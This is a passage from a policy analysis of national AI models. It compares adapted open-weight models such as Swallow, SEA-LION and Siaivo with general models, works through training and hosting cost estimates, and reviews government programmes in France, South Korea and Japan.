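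The models gained most in knowledge about Japan. The Swallow Project's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026) reports that the two gpt-oss versions improved by 13.0 and 11.4 points on a test of Japan-specific questions after 400 billion tokens of continued pretraining. The three Qwen versions, with 200 billion tokens, improved by 3.6 to 4.6 points on the same test. The project's *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026) compares one model after each stage of training. Its knowledge of Japan and its translation improved during continued pretraining and then stayed about the same, while the later stages mainly improved science, mathematics and code. This supports the case for continued pretraining, since fine-tuning added little local knowledge.

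Some English scores fell. The larger gpt-oss version dropped 8.6 points on a graduate-level science test, for reasons the team has not yet established, but gained 15 points on a mathematics competition. Two of the three Qwen versions had lower English averages than Alibaba's own fine-tuned models.

An outside test, *JOR-Bench* (2026), found losses in Japanese as well. It gives models operations research problems, such as allocating resources or planning production, in both languages. On the Japanese versions, the 8-billion-parameter Swallow model averaged 23.5 points below the unadapted Qwen 3, and the 32-billion-parameter model 7.4 points below. The larger Swallow model did much better than Qwen on one set of hard problems, and some results depended on which software library the models used. Even so, adaptation can apparently damage skills that the developers do not measure, since the Swallow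 team's own tests had shown the larger model ahead on almost every Japanese task.

### Ukraine's Siaivo

Ukraine calls its national model Siaivo, or "radiance". The mobile operator Kyivstar is funding and building it, the digital ministry coordinates data and experts, and the state will own the result. The ministry plans to publish the base version and the Ukrainian datasets. According to InternetUA's report on plans for Siaivo (2026), the ministry expects the model to support an assistant in Diia, the government services app, as well as tools for schools and for analysing legislation.

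Siaivo has no published scores yet. Kyivstar and the ministry first aimed for December 2025, then for spring 2026. They now plan to finish a test version by the end of December 2026 and open it to the public in January 2027. Much of the material they wanted was under copyright or not yet digitised, and few engineers in Ukraine had trained a large model before. In June 2026 the team was still finishing a 4-billion-parameter pilot to practise the whole process before paying for a larger run, according to Ekonomichna Pravda's report on the delays (2026).

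The delays have made the choice of base model harder. Ukrainian Wall's report on Siaivo (2026) described a plan to switch the large model from Gemma 3 to the newer Gemma 4, which would have meant redoing some of the tokeniser work. By August, reports again named Gemma 3 as the base. If Siaivo does use Gemma 3, it will open to the public 22 months after Google released that model. The gap was about six months for the latest large models from Swallow and SEA-LION.

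Two smaller projects that also adapted Gemma 3 give some idea of what to expect. MamayLM comes from the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, which coordinated the first full release with Ukraine's ministry. Lapa comes from Ukrainian developers and has its own tokeniser. When INSAIT released MamayLM, it reported that the model beat open models up to five times its size on Ukrainian tests, and beat GPT-5 mini, a small closed model, in conversations on Ukrainian topics.

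### Whether adapted models are still better

Adapted models usually perform better in the target language than their base models. But governments are choosing among all the models available when an adapted model is released, and adapted models compare much less favourably with those.

The best models are now hard to tell apart in Japanese conversation. The larger gpt-oss Swallow scored 0.916 on a Japanese dialogue test, compared with 0.906 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 0.897 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, both closed models from 2025. But a smaller, unadapted Qwen model also scored 0.916, and the Swallow team notes that the test no longer separates the top models.

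Pronunciation is a narrower test, and near-perfect scores are harder to reach because the same Japanese character can have several readings. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Grapheme-to-Phoneme Conversion* (2026) reports that adapting Llama 3.3 to Japanese cut its error score from 6.58 to 2.85. Kimi K2.5, a far larger open-weight model with no special Japanese adaptation, did better, with an error score of 1.35.

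General models have also caught up with adapted ones in Ukrainian. When Ukraine launched its official ranking of models in August 2026, the leaders included MamayLM and Lapa, both adapted from the previous generation of Gemma, and an unadapted Gemma 4, which was roughly level with them. Lapa was among the best at translation, while Gemma 4 stood out in following instructions and in logic.

Closed models do better still, at least on one independent test. Sergey Petrenko, who ranks models on their Ukrainian, reported in November that the latest version of Claude Opus had led his ranking for most of the past six months, with the Gemini models close behind. The Ukrainian adaptations were near the bottom, partly because they still used Gemma 3. Petrenko concedes in *Computer Review* (2026) that the rating system is imperfect, since every new model starts with the same score. That should overrate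 small models and underrate strong ones at first, so it probably doesn't explain the result.

The evidence is thinnest for the languages that most need adapted models. *SEA-LION-v4.8* compares the new models only with Nemotron, so it cannot show whether they beat Claude or Gemini in Burmese or Khmer. Nemotron scored 5 in Burmese, which shows that a strong general model can be nearly useless in a language with tens of millions of speakers, but another general model may be far better.

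### What remains when general models catch up

Efficiency is one lasting advantage. A small model with a good Ukrainian tokeniser can process more text on the same hardware, which matters to an agency with millions of routine documents and few advanced chips. The agency may not need the best model for simple work.

Dialects and minority languages are another reason to adapt an open model, because foreign companies have little commercial interest in them. Siaivo's developers want it to handle Crimean Tatar and minority dialects, according to StratNews Global's *Ukraine Develops National AI Model on Google's Gemma Framework*. But open weights do not make up for a lack of text in these languages. *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (2026) tested tokenisers on 100,000 documents for each of its main language groups, but had only 94 in Cyrillic Crimean Tatar.

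National law is a weaker reason to adapt a model than it may seem, because a ministry can supply a general model with the relevant statutes alongside each question and update them when the law changes, without retraining the model. Adaptation may still help the model understand legal language. Ukraine's official ranking does not yet measure this, though its developers plan to add tests on legislation.

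Cultural knowledge is harder to put into a prompt, because users don't always know what the model is missing. The larger SEA-LION model improved on cultural tests in all seven languages, but the smaller one scored lower in Tamil and Thai than the Nemotron model it started from. Further training on regional text therefore does not guarantee better cultural knowledge.

Ukraine also wants to keep confidential data in the country, which the OECD lists as a goal of the project alongside digital sovereignty. In July 2026, a week after Washington lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, a senior ministry official said that Ukraine would favour AI it could run on its own servers (Marchandon and Lo Nostro, 2026, *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says*). Claude's better Ukrainian does not help with either goal as long as the model runs on someone else's servers.

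But neither goal requires a national model. An unadapted Gemma 4 on a server in Kyiv would keep the data in Ukraine and let the government control the service, and it already does about as well in Ukrainian as the adapted models. For Japan and Ukraine, language is now a better reason to keep open-weight models as a fallback than to expect a national version to outperform the newest general models. The case for adaptation is stronger for Burmese, Khmer and Lao, if governments can find enough text.

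## The cost of adapting a model compared with training one

A government that wants its own model can adapt an open-weight model or train one from scratch. Adapting one is far cheaper because the base model's developer has already paid for pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage.

### The formula and a worked example

The standard estimate of training computation is

*C ≈ 6 × N × D*

where *C* is the total number of arithmetic operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text, counting repeats. To predict a token, a model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Some models are sparse, meaning that they use only part of their parameters for each token, and for these *N* counts only the part in use.

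The table shows the formula's results for a model with 70 billion parameters, assuming that each chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the advertised peak of Nvidia's H100.

| | Training from scratch | Continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 100 billion |
| Operations | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 × 10²² |
| Chip-hours | 4.4 million | 29,000 |
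| Cost | $8.8 million | $58,000 |

Continued pretraining is 150 times cheaper here because it uses 150 times less text. The price of chips changes the totals but not the ratio. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on an Italian model, assumes a similar price of €2 an hour for older A100 chips. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses Amazon's price of $14.21 an hour for the newer B200. At that price, if a B200 does twice the work of the chip assumed here, the totals rise to about $31 million and $207,000.

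Even $31 million would not cover the cost of training a frontier model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI, puts training programmes for the 2026 frontier in the hundreds of millions of dollars and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. Both figures are rough outside estimates. Older models are much cheaper to match. By the paper's estimate, reproducing a 2023 model whose training had cost tens of millions of dollars would take less than $10 million in 2026, so a determined state can still build a model that matches the frontier of a few years earlier.

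### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers one successful run. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the computing used to adapt a model for Indian languages. The main phase of continued pretraining, on 974 billion tokens, took about 25,100 hours on H200 chips. This was less than in the worked example, despite ten times as much text, because the model is sparse and uses far fewer parameters per token. All the listed stages together took about 53,200 hours, more than double the main phase, with 17,200 for fine-tuning. The list also excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and the computing used to translate training data.

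Staff usually cost more than chips in an adaptation project. Twenty people working for a year at $150,000 each would cost $3 million, about fifty times the $58,000 chip bill. If a from-scratch project had the same team, the totals would be $3.1 million for adaptation and $11.8 million for training from scratch. Training from scratch would then cost about four times as much, compared with 150 times as much for chips alone. The real ratio is probably somewhere in between, since training from scratch takes more people with rarer skills. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a decision framework for governments, lists data engineering, infrastructure, model training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) among the skills needed. Both kinds of project also have to pay for data and for tests that reflect national priorities.

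Serving users can take more computation than adapting the model. Processing a token for a user takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training takes. Serving a model adapted on 100 billion tokens therefore takes as much computation as the adaptation did once the model has processed 300 billion tokens for users. Half a million civil servants each using 20,000 tokens a day would reach that total in 30 working days. *With love, from Switzerland* (Public AI, 2025) reports that the non-profit set aside more than 115,000 chip-hours on 20 clusters to offer Switzerland's Apertus model to the public when it was released, about four times what the adaptation example needs.

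### Apertus

Apertus almost exactly matches the from-scratch model in the table. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, published it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained on 15 trillion tokens. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Apertus* that training the larger model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, 7% more than the formula gives. The main run used about 6 million chip-hours, but they consider this an underestimate because it excludes failures, downtime and early performance problems. They think repeating the run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips. That is about 8.8 million chip-hours, twice the figure in the table, and would cost almost $18 million at $2 per chip-hour.

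The resources for Apertus came from a wider research programme that also supports models for other fields. According to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, the programme began in December 2023 with more than 10 million chip-hours and has 20 million Swiss francs from the ETH Domain, the group of federal research institutions. The main Apertus run alone was equivalent to more than half of the initial chip-hours.

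Some of that time went on problems that a team adapting a finished model mostly avoids. CSCS engineers worked around a faulty chip driver and patched a bug in the Linux operating system that crashed the machines. Late in the run, the team switched to a less precise number format, which made training 26% faster. About 300 billion tokens later, the model's errors rose sharply, and the team went back to an earlier copy. Those 300 billion tokens were three times as much text as the whole adaptation example used.

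Hernández-Cano and colleagues also suspect that they set the larger model's learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, too low. Their schedule left no time to find the right value at full scale, but they had tested other design choices on small models first. A 3-billion-parameter version of the final design learned as much as a standard one from 30–40% fewer tokens.

They then compared Apertus with other models, including earlier ones that German, Spanish and Italian teams had trained from scratch. The table gives average scores in per cent.

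| Model | Origin | Maths and coding | Cultural knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 7B | Italy | 14.5 | 39.1 |
| Salamandra 7B | Spain | 19.4 | 52.8 |
| Teuken 7B | Germany | 27.7 | 49.7 |
| Apertus 8B | Switzerland | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | United States | 60.0 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | China | 68.8 | 60.4 |
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | 54.4 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | United States | 74.3 | 69.6 |
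| Qwen2.5 72B | China | 74.6 | 66.8 |

Apertus was much better than the other national models of its size but much worse than Llama and Qwen at mathematics and coding. Even on questions about Switzerland, the larger Apertus scored lower than Llama 3.3 (67.2 against 74.3). But Apertus was better than Llama at translating Romansh, Switzerland's smallest official language.

More computing power alone would not have closed the gap. *Buy versus Build an LLM* puts the pretraining of Llama 3.3 70B at about 7 million chip-hours, close to what Apertus used. Hernández-Cano and colleagues attribute part of Apertus's weakness in mathematics and coding to its lack of reinforcement learning, which most of the other models had undergone.

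A year later, Apertus had more than four million downloads and at least 70 known deployments (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus but had not used it for clients because the agency did not think it was ready. An engineer at Artificialy, a company that works with Apertus extensively, estimated that the first version launched about two years behind the best American models. Version 1.5, from July 2026, reasons better and can handle images and audio, and version 2.0 is due in 2027. One of the project's leaders told CSCS (2026) that the aim is trustworthy and transparent AI, not competition with frontier models.

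A country can also train a model from scratch on a far smaller budget. Training the Italian EngGPT2 took about 250,000 chip-hours and cost an estimated €500,000. Its chips ran at 21% of their peak speed on average, which implies roughly 5.5 × 10²² operations for pretraining. That is less than 1% of what Apertus used and about a third more than the adaptation example. With roughly the compute needed to adapt a large model, a government can therefore train a new one that is much smaller or trained on much less text.

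### When training from scratch becomes the better choice

With enough text and computing, a model trained from scratch on one language overtakes an adapted one. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) estimated in *ATLAS* at what point this happens. For each of eight languages, they trained models with 2 billion parameters both from scratch and by continuing the training of a multilingual model. They tracked each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, during training.

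The adapted model starts with a lower loss than the new model because it already has some ability in the language, but its loss falls more slowly. The two losses become equal after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Beyond that point, the new model is better for the same amount of further computing.

Larger models cross later. Longpre and colleagues found that the computation needed to reach the crossover grows as *N*^1.65, so doubling a model's size roughly triples it. Dividing by 6*N* gives the number of tokens. (The paper prints two coefficients for the curve. The estimates below use 1,113,708, which fits its results for 2 billion parameters.)

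| Parameters | Tokens at the crossover |
|---|---|
| 2 billion | About 210 billion |
| 8 billion | About 510 billion |
| 70 billion | About 2.1 trillion |

On this estimate, adaptation was the right choice for the 8-billion-parameter SEA-LION model, which was trained on a further 200 billion tokens, and is clearly right for the 70-billion-parameter example with 100 billion tokens. Few national languages are likely to have two trillion tokens of usable text, so most governments would run out of text before they reached the crossover for a large model.

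The last row is an extrapolation, since the study's largest models had 8 billion parameters. The curve also ignores the declining value of repeated training text. More importantly, the crossover depends on the base model. The study's base model was trained on little text in each language, with English making up 5% of the total and each of the others 1.4%. Current Gemma and Qwen models have had far more training, which should move the crossover further away. Loss in one language also does not measure skills such as coding, which an adapted model can inherit from its base. These last three points all favour adaptation, though a base model that is very weak in the language, or splits it into too many tokens, would be easier to overtake.

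### Reasons other than cost

Many governments train models from scratch anyway. According to Consensus Drift, of the 40 government-backed language models outside the United States and China whose approach is known, 17 were built from scratch, 19 were built on an open-weight base, and 4 used both approaches. If governments chose on computing costs alone, far fewer of these models would have been built from scratch.

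A team may train its own model, rather than adapt one, to choose the licence and control the training data. Apertus's licence allows commercial use. The Apertus team removed personal data and excluded websites that had opted out of AI crawling, even where older web archives still held their pages. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that leaving out some data affects performance, but his team still built a version of SEA-LION on Apertus because researchers can see exactly what went into it.

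A third reason to train a model is to build skills. In *Apertus*, EPFL's release announcement, the director of CSCS describes the project as a way to strengthen expertise across research, society and industry. Engineers who have run a training job on 4,096 chips can run another, and they would learn much less about how to do this by adapting a finished model.

Training from scratch also protects a country against a shortage of base models, which matters more now that Meta has held back its newest model and Beijing has drafted export controls. It also helps other countries, since 43 of the 50 government-backed models that Consensus Drift counts are open in some form or due to be. The protection does not extend to hardware. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the paper on Germany's government-funded Soofi model, thanks Nvidia's engineers for invaluable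 help.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) argues that building national models from scratch is often a poor use of public money, because they soon fall behind and because much of AI's value lies in its applications. It recommends instead that governments build the capacity to adapt and run other people's open models. Ukraine's acting digital minister agrees in the foreword that "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer". The record of Apertus supports the claim that national models fall behind. But this approach depends on somebody continuing to publish good base models, and if every government followed it, only American and Chinese companies and a few others such as Mistral would be left to do so.

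Sharing the cost is a possible compromise. Jacob Taylor and Joshua Tan propose in the Taipei Times that middle powers jointly pretrain a family of open base models. They think participants could then move up to 70% of their own pretraining budgets to later stages of training and to distribution. Tan helps run the service that offers Apertus to the public, so he has a stake in the idea.

### Paying for API access instead

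For ordinary office use, API access is cheap. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol cost $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output, according to *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. If officials send three tokens for every one they receive, each million tokens of output costs $16, including the input. At that rate, API access for an official who receives 5,000 tokens of answers a day, 22 days a month, costs about $21 a year.

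At that rate, the $58,000 for the adaptation run would buy a year's access for about 2,800 officials, and the $8.8 million for training from scratch would buy it for about 410,000. A government that trains a model still has to pay for servers to run it. Agents that work through long tasks on their own use far more tokens, so a government that relies on them would have a much larger API bill.

Self-hosting an existing open-weight model avoids the training cost. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) calculates how long it takes for API bills to add up to the cost of owning the hardware. One of its examples is a $60,000 server with four A100 chips, which runs Qwen3-235B at 400 tokens a second, or about 253 million tokens a month if it works eight hours a day for 22 days. The same output from GPT-6 Sol would cost about $4,050. The server would use about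 $42 of electricity a month, so it would pay for itself in 15 months if it were always busy during office hours and cost nothing to maintain.

With staff included, the break-even level of use is

*T = F ÷ (p − h)*

where *T* is millions of tokens of output per month, *F* the monthly cost of staff, *p* the API price per million tokens of output and *h* the cost of hardware and electricity for the same amount. Spread over three years, the server costs about $1,710 a month, which makes *h* $6.74 at full load. The table assumes one engineer at $12,500 a month.

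| Case | API price (*p*) | Hardware cost (*h*) | Break-even output per month | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full load in office hours | $16 | $6.74 | 1.35 billion tokens | 12,000 |
| Half load | $16 | $13.49 | 5 billion | 45,000 |
| Server five times as productive | $16 | $1.35 | 0.85 billion | 7,800 |
| API price halves | $8 | $6.74 | 10 billion | 90,000 |

Self-hosting starts to save money at roughly one to ten billion tokens of output a month. In the first case, that takes five or six servers. Below about 42% load, the hardware alone costs more than the API, so self-hosting never saves money. The third row may be the most realistic for a well-run service, because newer chips and software can handle many more requests at once. But Qwen3-235B dates from the first half of 2025 and is much weaker than GPT-6 Sol. A server for the larger Kimi K2 costs four times as much and produces only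 twice the output, so its hardware cost per token is the same as in the half-load case.

A government can also pay a company to host an open-weight model. Any company with the hardware can offer the same model, so hosts compete on price. They can also keep their chips busy around the clock by serving customers in several time zones, while a server that a ministry uses only in office hours is idle for three-quarters of the month. If a host charges less than $6.74 per million output tokens, input included, the ministry in the first case can never run the model more cheaply itself. For most agencies, cost is therefore a good reason to want open-weight models on the market, but it seldom justifies buying servers to run them.

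## National AI companies and industrial policy

Governments that download or adapt open-weight models rely on someone else to train a good model and release it for free. Several developers in middle powers do this, often with funding from their governments, even though giving away a model that cost millions to train looks like poor business.

### Why a follower publishes its weights

A company has the most reason to publish its model's weights when the model is not the best available. If a free Chinese model is just as good, few customers will pay much for API access to the company's own, so it loses little by giving the weights away. In return it gets users, and outside developers who find faults, write tools and build products on the model. Publishing also helps a little-known company win trust, because a customer such as a bank can test the model on its own machines before signing a contract,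 and will still have the model if the company fails.

As an invented example, suppose a company behind the leading AI developers could earn €50 million a year from a closed model. If it published the weights, API sales would fall to €20 million, but hosting, support and custom work would bring in €60 million, leaving the company €30 million better off. Now suppose its next model is among the best in the world and could earn €1 billion a year if it stayed closed. If publishing the weights cut API sales to €300 million and brought in €200 million of other work, the company would be €500 million a year worse off.

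The other work is providing what a file of weights lacks. France's Mistral sells tools for training custom models, an AI agent and computing capacity, according to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. It also hosts other developers' models. Canada's Cohere has published Command A+, its most powerful model at the time, but its main customers are businesses, which it serves with a product called North. Co-founder Nick Frosst says open releases bring the models to consumers, whom the company otherwise hardly reaches (McLauchlan 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). This business is vulnerable because a large cloud company may host the model more cheaply than its developer can.

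### What the government gets, and what it can ask for

A domestic developer employs engineers who might otherwise leave for California, and it gives ministries a supplier subject to their own country's law. Open release spreads the benefit of a subsidy, since other companies can build on the model without paying its developer. It also protects the public's investment if the developer is sold. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay in favour of national models, mentions that Aleph Alpha, Germany's best-known developer of language models in 2023, now belongs to Cohere.

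A government can make subsidies conditional on open release or the use of domestic computing, and can offer public contracts as a further reward. These contracts are especially useful to a company that gives its model away, because it has less to sell and needs dependable customers. South Korea has gone furthest with contracts. Bidders to run its free public AI service must use domestic models for at least 80% of the service, and may use foreign ones only where no domestic model is suitable, according to Park's report on the tender (2026) in the Electronic Times. The rule guarantees demand for domestic models, but makes it hard to tell whether anyone would have chosen them freely.

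India mainly subsidises computing. Chatham House puts India's sovereign AI strategy at $1.25 billion. By late 2025 the IndiaAI Mission was offering Indian developers and researchers about 38,000 chips at around 65 rupees (75 US cents) an hour, far below commercial prices. Subsidised chips help companies train closed models as much as open ones, so the policy is evidence that India wants domestic models but does not show whether it wants them to be open.

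The public contracts Canada has promised do not require open release, but Cohere publishes model weights anyway, which suggests that its business interest is enough reason to do so for now.

### France and Mistral

The clearest case of governments defending their AI companies dates from November 2023, when the EU was finishing its AI Act. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for developers of foundation models. France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper, arguing that the law should regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct and publish "model cards" describing each model's capabilities and limitations, with no penalties at first.

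France had Mistral, then seven months old, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it, campaigned against the rules. In December, negotiators agreed on binding duties, with lighter ones for open models. President Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced.

This shows that governments will defend a domestic developer, but it is weaker evidence that they were defending openness, because their proposal would have spared closed models too. Italy signed without having a developer as prominent as Mistral, so a general dislike of regulation probably played a part. In February 2024, less than three months after the deal, Mistral released its best model, Mistral Large, only as a service and announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament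 felt misled because they had heard the company presented as Europe's independent, open alternative.

Mistral has since released both closed and open models. In May 2025 it sold access to Mistral Medium 3 without publishing the weights, but that December it published the weights of the larger Mistral Large 3 under a licence that allows free commercial use. By then several Chinese companies were giving away models at least as good, so keeping Large 3 closed would probably have protected few sales.

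Mistral's finances are strong by European standards. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in a round led by South Korea's Samsung. Luxembourg and Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, also invested. Mistral says it serves more than 125 large companies, including Airbus and HSBC, and is on track for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue, according to Calcalist's *Mistral raises $3.5 billion at $24 billion valuation*. A company can therefore publish much of its work and still grow, though Mistral also earns revenue from closed models and from renting out computing power.

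Mistral's American competitors raise far more money. By the time of Mistral's round, Anthropic had raised about $100 billion in 2026, roughly thirty times as much as Mistral (The French Tech Journal, 2026). Brookings adds that Mistral relies increasingly on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers. France's national champion therefore gives the country a domestic supplier of models, but one that depends partly on American companies for both its inputs and its sales.

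### South Korea's competition

South Korea set up a contest to produce national champions. In June 2025 the science ministry invited teams to build models that perform at least 95% as well as the world's leading ones. It picked five teams and planned to eliminate some every six months until two were left. The teams get chips, help with the cost of data and the right to call themselves "K-AI" companies, according to a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim (2026).

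The ministry also required them to build their models "from scratch". They could use open-source tools but had to reset any borrowed weights and retrain them on their own data, according to Asia Business Daily. No outside licence could restrict what South Korea did with the models, The Korea Times reported in *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026).

In January 2026 this rule eliminated Naver Cloud, part of the country's biggest internet company. Naver had used an encoder with weights taken unchanged from Alibaba's Qwen. An encoder converts input such as images into a form the language model can process. Only NC AI would have been eliminated on scores alone. Naver said it had its own encoder but accepted the decision. Other teams were also accused of copying. When the ministry offered a second chance, Naver, NC AI and Kakao all declined, according to Financial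 News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). The start-up Motif Technologies took the vacant place.

The rule makes teams learn every part of the work, which helps if the aim is to build skills, but it seems too strict as protection against dependence. Alibaba cannot take back an encoder that Naver has already downloaded, and Naver could have replaced it later. The government has since chosen Naver to build two large cybersecurity models, which it plans to release as open source, according to Financial News' *NAVER Cloud Begins Developing Two 700B-Class Cybersecurity-Specialized AI Models* (2026). Naver is also developing open models with Nvidia.

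The second round, in August, caused another dispute. Motif's model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which the ministry said placed it tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, according to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. Motif went out all the same. At its request the ministry published every team's marks, which Choi, Ahn and Seo (2026) reported for the news site iNews24:

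| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Without the users' marks, Motif would have come second, 0.1 points behind Upstage, and LG would have been eliminated. The ministry said Motif's model was less usable and less widely applicable than the others. Rewarding those qualities is reasonable if the aim is adoption, but it favours established companies such as SK Telecom, which already used its model in large commercial services.

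The programme is tied less closely to openness than to independence. The licensing condition covers what the teams take from others and does not by itself require them to publish anything. Still, LG, SK Telecom and Upstage posted the weights of their first-round models on Hugging Face, under different licences.

### From a contest to a state investment

By September 2026 the government was reviewing the whole programme, on which it had spent about 200 billion won ($150 million) (Herald Economy, 2026). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, insisted that the project would continue, but said the country had to take seriously that many workplaces still used Chinese open-weight models. He said the next goal should be models people choose to use, rather than slightly higher benchmark scores (Seo, 2026, iNews24). Officials blamed the pace of foreign progress, especially Anthropic's Claude Mythos.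 Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, replied that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the programme began, and that the country had lacked a strategy (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

In October the ministry announced a second project, more than twenty times as expensive. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the state will invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), which companies must match. Of the state's money, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won is for training data. The old contest will continue, but it will now focus on models for particular industries. Its two winners can join the new project or stay with the industry-specific work.

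Discussing the new project's target in an interview published by Ahn (2026), Ryu Je-myung, South Korea's second vice science minister, called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies, but thought the country could come close to the best Chinese open models. Anyone can download those models for free, so the funding would give South Korea independence from Chinese releases and the ability to make the next model, but it would not give most users a better model than they could already get.

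Two South Korean academics interviewed for *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) doubt that the country needs both projects. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave the winners of the contest with few users. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the first project was also meant to produce a frontier model, and that frontier models will be different again next year.

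### Japan's Noetra

Japan has gathered its companies into one project, Noetra, instead of making them compete. NEDO, the government agency that funds industrial research, selected Noetra to build models for robots and other machines. Noetra's backers include MUFG Bank, and its research effort brings together the public institute AIST, the AI company Preferred Networks and industrial companies such as Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda. Its planned cluster will have nearly three times as many Rubin chips as South Korea intends to buy for its frontier project.

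It is unclear whether outsiders will be able to download Noetra's model. Noetra's main advantage is data from its members' factories and machines, and competing manufacturers may be reluctant to make a model trained on that data public. Brookings suggests training methods that leave the raw data in each plant. These would make it easier for members to contribute data, but would not determine who can have the finished weights. Members could keep the model to themselves, which would serve their industrial interests but not help other countries.

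Japan's NEDO accepts foreign components much more readily than South Korea's government does. In South Korea's contest, a single Qwen component was enough to disqualify a team. NEDO, for one of its prizes, counts a model as Japanese if a company or university registered and working in Japan made it by further training an existing model, even a foreign one. Another NEDO programme supports Asilla, a company that is adapting Qwen models to recognise unusual events in security-camera footage, using eight million examples of its own (NEDO's summary of the project). Asilla plans to add the result to its existing product.

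Japan's approach produces usable products sooner and uses what Japanese companies have that others lack. Noetra may be partly a hedge against foreign base models becoming unavailable.

### Are national models worth the money?

In *Open-source AI critical for middle powers' global standing* (2026), the Tony Blair Institute calls national frontier models "a distraction" for most governments and expects them to fall behind within months. It would rather governments fund shared datasets, software tools and tests, and use their purchasing to support open standards.

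South Korea's experience mostly supports this on performance. Ranking tenth in the world is a remarkable result for a start-up, but within about a year of the first call the government had decided that its original plan could not keep up. Adoption looks worse, as ChatGPT had 23.45 million monthly users in April 2026 in a country of about 52 million people, according to a column by Lee Seung-hyun (2026). Lee nonetheless wants both national projects to continue.

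*Against Comparative Advantage* makes the opposite case, using the history of South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank advised the country to favour machinery over steel. South Korea had no iron ore of its own and little domestic demand, and neighbouring Japan was the world's most efficient producer. The American export bank refused a loan to the new steelmaker, POSCO. The government went ahead anyway, and in 1981 the World Bank called POSCO the most efficient steel producer in the world. The essay's author had worked for the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which decided that a "BritGPT" would be a poor use of public money. The author worries that such advice now resembles the World Bank's advice to South Korea.

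POSCO's story shows that advisers can underestimate how much a country will learn by doing, but it has serious limits as a guide to AI models. A steelworks produces for decades, while a model loses much of its value in a year. POSCO could sell ordinary steel at a good price, but a developer with an ordinary model competes against better ones that are free. POSCO is also famous because it succeeded, and a fair assessment of the policy would have to include the state-backed industries that failed.

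The essay proposes something more modest than the comparison suggests. National laboratories would advance the best open models, rather than compete with the best American ones, to provide a fallback if access to American models became severely limited. A better fallback would also strengthen middle powers in negotiations and put pressure on American prices. These benefits don't require a national model to win many users in normal times, so weak adoption is less damaging to this argument than to South Korea's original plan. But if Kimi or Qwen is better than the national model and still available, the national model adds little to the fallback a country already has.

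Caffarra is more concerned with who keeps the profits. She argues that if European manufacturers build their industrial AI on American laboratories' models, the laboratories will capture much of the value, and Europe's dependence on American clouds will spread into its factories. She wants Europe to build its own stack, from computing capacity to applications. She thinks the assumption that industry needs frontier models rests largely on the laboratories' own announcements. Bae similarly says that industry often needs models chosen for cost, speed, security and specialisation rather than size.

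Her argument therefore holds up fairly well even if European models are behind. A factory may do well with a year-old model, and if it holds the weights, nobody can raise the price or withdraw access. But this is a stronger argument for control over the model than for a national champion. A European manufacturer could get the same control from an adapted Qwen or Gemma model, as the Tony Blair Institute recommends. The rest of her programme would also be hard to carry out, since even Mistral, Europe's best-funded developer, depends on American chips.

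On the evidence so far, trying to match the frontier AI companies looks like a poor use of a middle power's money. A smaller programme that maintains a group of engineers who can train a good open model is easier to justify, especially if governments share the cost. Its value depends on how likely middle powers are to lose access to new foreign open models.

### When a champion has reason to close its models

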